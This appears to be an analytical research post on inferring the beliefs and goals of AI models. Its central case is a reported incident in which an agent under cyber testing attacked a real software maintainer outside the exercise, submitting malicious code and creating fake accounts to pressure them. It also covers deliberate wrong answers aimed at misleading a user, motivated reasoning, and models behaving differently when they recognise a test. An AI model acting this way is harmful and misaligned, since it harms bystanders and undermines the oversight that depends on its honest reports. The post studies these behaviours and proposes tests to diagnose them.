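In the leftovers example, Tern rejects most hospital food that is more than a day old. One explanation is that when Tern plans hospital meals, it believes leftovers keep for only a day. Another is that it has the same belief about leftovers everywhere but is more cautious when the people eating are ill. If a level of caution takes as many bits to describe as a belief, the two descriptions have the same length and make the same predictions about the hospital's food. Counting bits can show that Tern treats the hospital differently, but not whether the difference is in what Tern believes or in what it wants.

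Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which someone who knows two can often predict the third. In their example, a dog whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden once outside. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it goes on whining as before, a learned habit is the more likely explanation.

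This works because the owner's scepticism changes the chance that a trick would succeed, while the dog presumably still wants to play. The result would only be suggestive, though, because a dog that was trying to deceive might also keep whining if it knew its owner usually gave in.

Changing one side of the triad without changing the other is much harder with a language model. A new prompt may change what the model believes, change what it is trying to do, or lead it to pretend. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity.

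The role-playing prompts in MASK, the test of lying, gave a different result. When Smith and colleagues then told the model it could stop role-playing and describe itself, Gemini almost always went back to being Gemini. It also seemed to recognize that many of the scenarios were made up. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of such a prompt most likely had, a common answer was AI safety researcher. The question itself might have raised the suspicion, so this doesn't establish what the model thought while role-playing.

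Goals can be just as unclear. In another test, a user claimed that the correct answer to a science question would help make a weapon, and allowed the model to reply only with a letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to mislead the user. But it then frequently explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably trying both to refuse and to follow the format. They also allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to hide it.

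There may also be no fact about a belief's exact content. Someone who gets to the office without a keycard may say that it's at home. Smith and colleagues doubt that this person must have a more exact belief, such as that it's on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Attributing the belief that it's at home lets us predict that the person will go back for it, and a more detailed belief is worth attributing only if it helps to predict something further, such as where they will look first.

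Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier cases than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. In an incident soon afterward, an agent's actions did contradict what it said.

### An attack in a test with real people in reach

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden flag. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that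 no real-world harm resulted. The same model was also responsible for the PyPI incident, which was a separate event.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was still unsure in August how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. What it believed affects what people can accuse it of. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes its conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. But a model can ignore a harm only if it has some idea that the harm exists, and fake accounts in a fictional exercise with no real people in it would deceive nobody.

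Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without an internet connection. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. The researchers then either let the model continue, with another system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

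With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm. With all 16, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25.

The experiment was designed to compare what models say when asked with what they do when acting. Saying that Mythos 5 believes the attack is harmful "when asked but not when acting" therefore uses a split that was part of the design, though it may look like a domain narrowed to rescue a failed claim. The split also applies beyond Mythos 5, since six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

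The split also saves bits. Suppose 25 separate answers had all called the attack harmful, alongside the 25 attacks. One belief that governed both would predict half of these 50 results and take 60 bits, which is more than listing them. Two attributions would predict them all and take 20 bits. But giving each of the three attacks that followed the explicit ban its own attribution would take 30 bits, while recording them as errors takes about 13, so it is better to say that the ban usually works.

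However, "when asked" should specify how the model was asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their answers. In another experiment, the researchers told Mythos 5 to investigate the maintainer and report back, and it concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated. That experiment's environment was itself simulated, so it is hard to say what the right conclusion would have been.

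### Missing, outweighed or pretended

There are at least three ways to explain the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. The belief that the maintainer is real may be missing when the model acts, much as Tern's information about Orders seems to be missing when Tern runs commands. The belief may be present but outweighed by the goal of getting the flag. Or the model may take the whole scene as pretence, including the statements that the maintainer is real, and give the answer that suits the story.

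A simple rule with invented numbers shows why the attack alone can't separate a missing belief from an outweighed one. Suppose a model attacks whenever

*v* > *p* × *h*

where *v* is the value it puts on the flag, *p* is its confidence that the target is real, and *h* is how much it minds harming a real person. Let *v* be 10. A model with a missing belief might have *p* = 0.01 and *h* = 200, and a ruthless one might have *p* = 1 and *h* = 2. In both cases *p* × *h* is 2, so both attack. Halving the value of the flag changes nothing for either, and making the harm ten times as bad stops both. Only evidence about the target separates them. If it raises the first model's confidence to 0.5, *p* × *h* becomes 100 and that model stops, but the ruthless one was already certain and carries on.

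The 16 clarifications were evidence of this kind, and Mythos 5 carried on. That seems to show that something else outweighed harm to a real person, but only if the clarifications raised its confidence *while it was acting*. The evidence that they did is that they changed its answers to direct questions. Relying on those answers assumes that the belief carries over from answering to acting, which is the point in dispute.

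The explicit ban was in the same summary as the clarifications and stopped most of the attacks, so Mythos 5 was evidently using the summary when it acted. It can't have lacked the belief simply because it overlooked that text. Perhaps it responds more to being told what is allowed than to being told who will be hurt. But the ban came with another statement that the targets were real, so the researchers could separate the two by putting the ban alone under the same prominent heading in some runs and the statement alone in others.

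The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated are evidence that it had no settled belief that it was attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. In one, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. In another, it argued that a proper exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so this person couldn't be one. That argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise. Every invalid justification they observed favoured continuing.

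As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task. If they are right, the goal helped produce the belief, as in Davidson's account of self-deception, and neither "missing" nor "outweighed" describes the case on its own.

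Anthropic found similar signs in the PyPI incident. It showed separate instances of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received, one at a time and without the preceding context. These instances were much more likely to think the outputs came from a real system. Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence became unambiguous, which is hard to explain if it had known all along and didn't care. But it also sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Those details fit an outweighed belief better. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone.

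The pretence explanation has less support. Mythos 5 considered in only 9 per cent of the replays whether the results of its actions were simulated, and Anthropic's separate instances easily recognised a real system. But written reasoning can leave things out, and a model that suspected the replays were simulated would have been right.

### Tests that would tell them apart

The researchers could recruit a volunteer to maintain a small software project and let the agent reach that person only through a sealed, monitored channel. The statement that the maintainer is real would then be true, and the malicious code could not spread. The three explanations predict different next actions by the agent.

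| Test during the attack | Belief missing | Belief outweighed | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow one check on whether the maintainer has seen a message: a panel that tracks simulated characters, or a wait for a human reply | Opens the panel | Waits for the reply | Waits, if the story has a human maintainer |
| Have the agent state whether a real person would be harmed, then let it continue | Attacks less | Attacks as before | Attacks as before |
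| Suspend the exercise, confirm from outside it that the maintainer is real, then resume with the flag worth as much as before | Attacks less | Attacks as before | Stops |

The agent wants to know whether its message has arrived, and its choice of how to check is useful because neither option hurts anyone. The choice therefore depends on what the agent takes the maintainer to be, not on how much it minds causing harm. This repairs the triad, because the agent's goal in this decision isn't in doubt. The message from outside then lets us tell pretence from a belief that was outweighed.

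The researchers could test separately for motivated reasoning by giving some agents the flag before asking whether the maintainer is real, while other agents are still looking for it. Both groups would see the same evidence. If the agents that no longer need the attack judge the evidence better, the goal has been distorting the other agents' belief. Having an agent state the facts before it acts would then be a weak safeguard, because it might state that the maintainer was simulated.

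Results from newer models show how much the range of an attribution can matter. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs.

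cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes a way of investigating this. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model privately treats the situation as a test, and a judge scores how clearly those signs connect to a choice it makes. For Mythos 5.2, the connection was clear in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, but cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that for the newer models, the exercises support the claim that they avoid attacking outsiders in tests they can recognise, and leave open what they would do in a test, or a job, that they took to be real.
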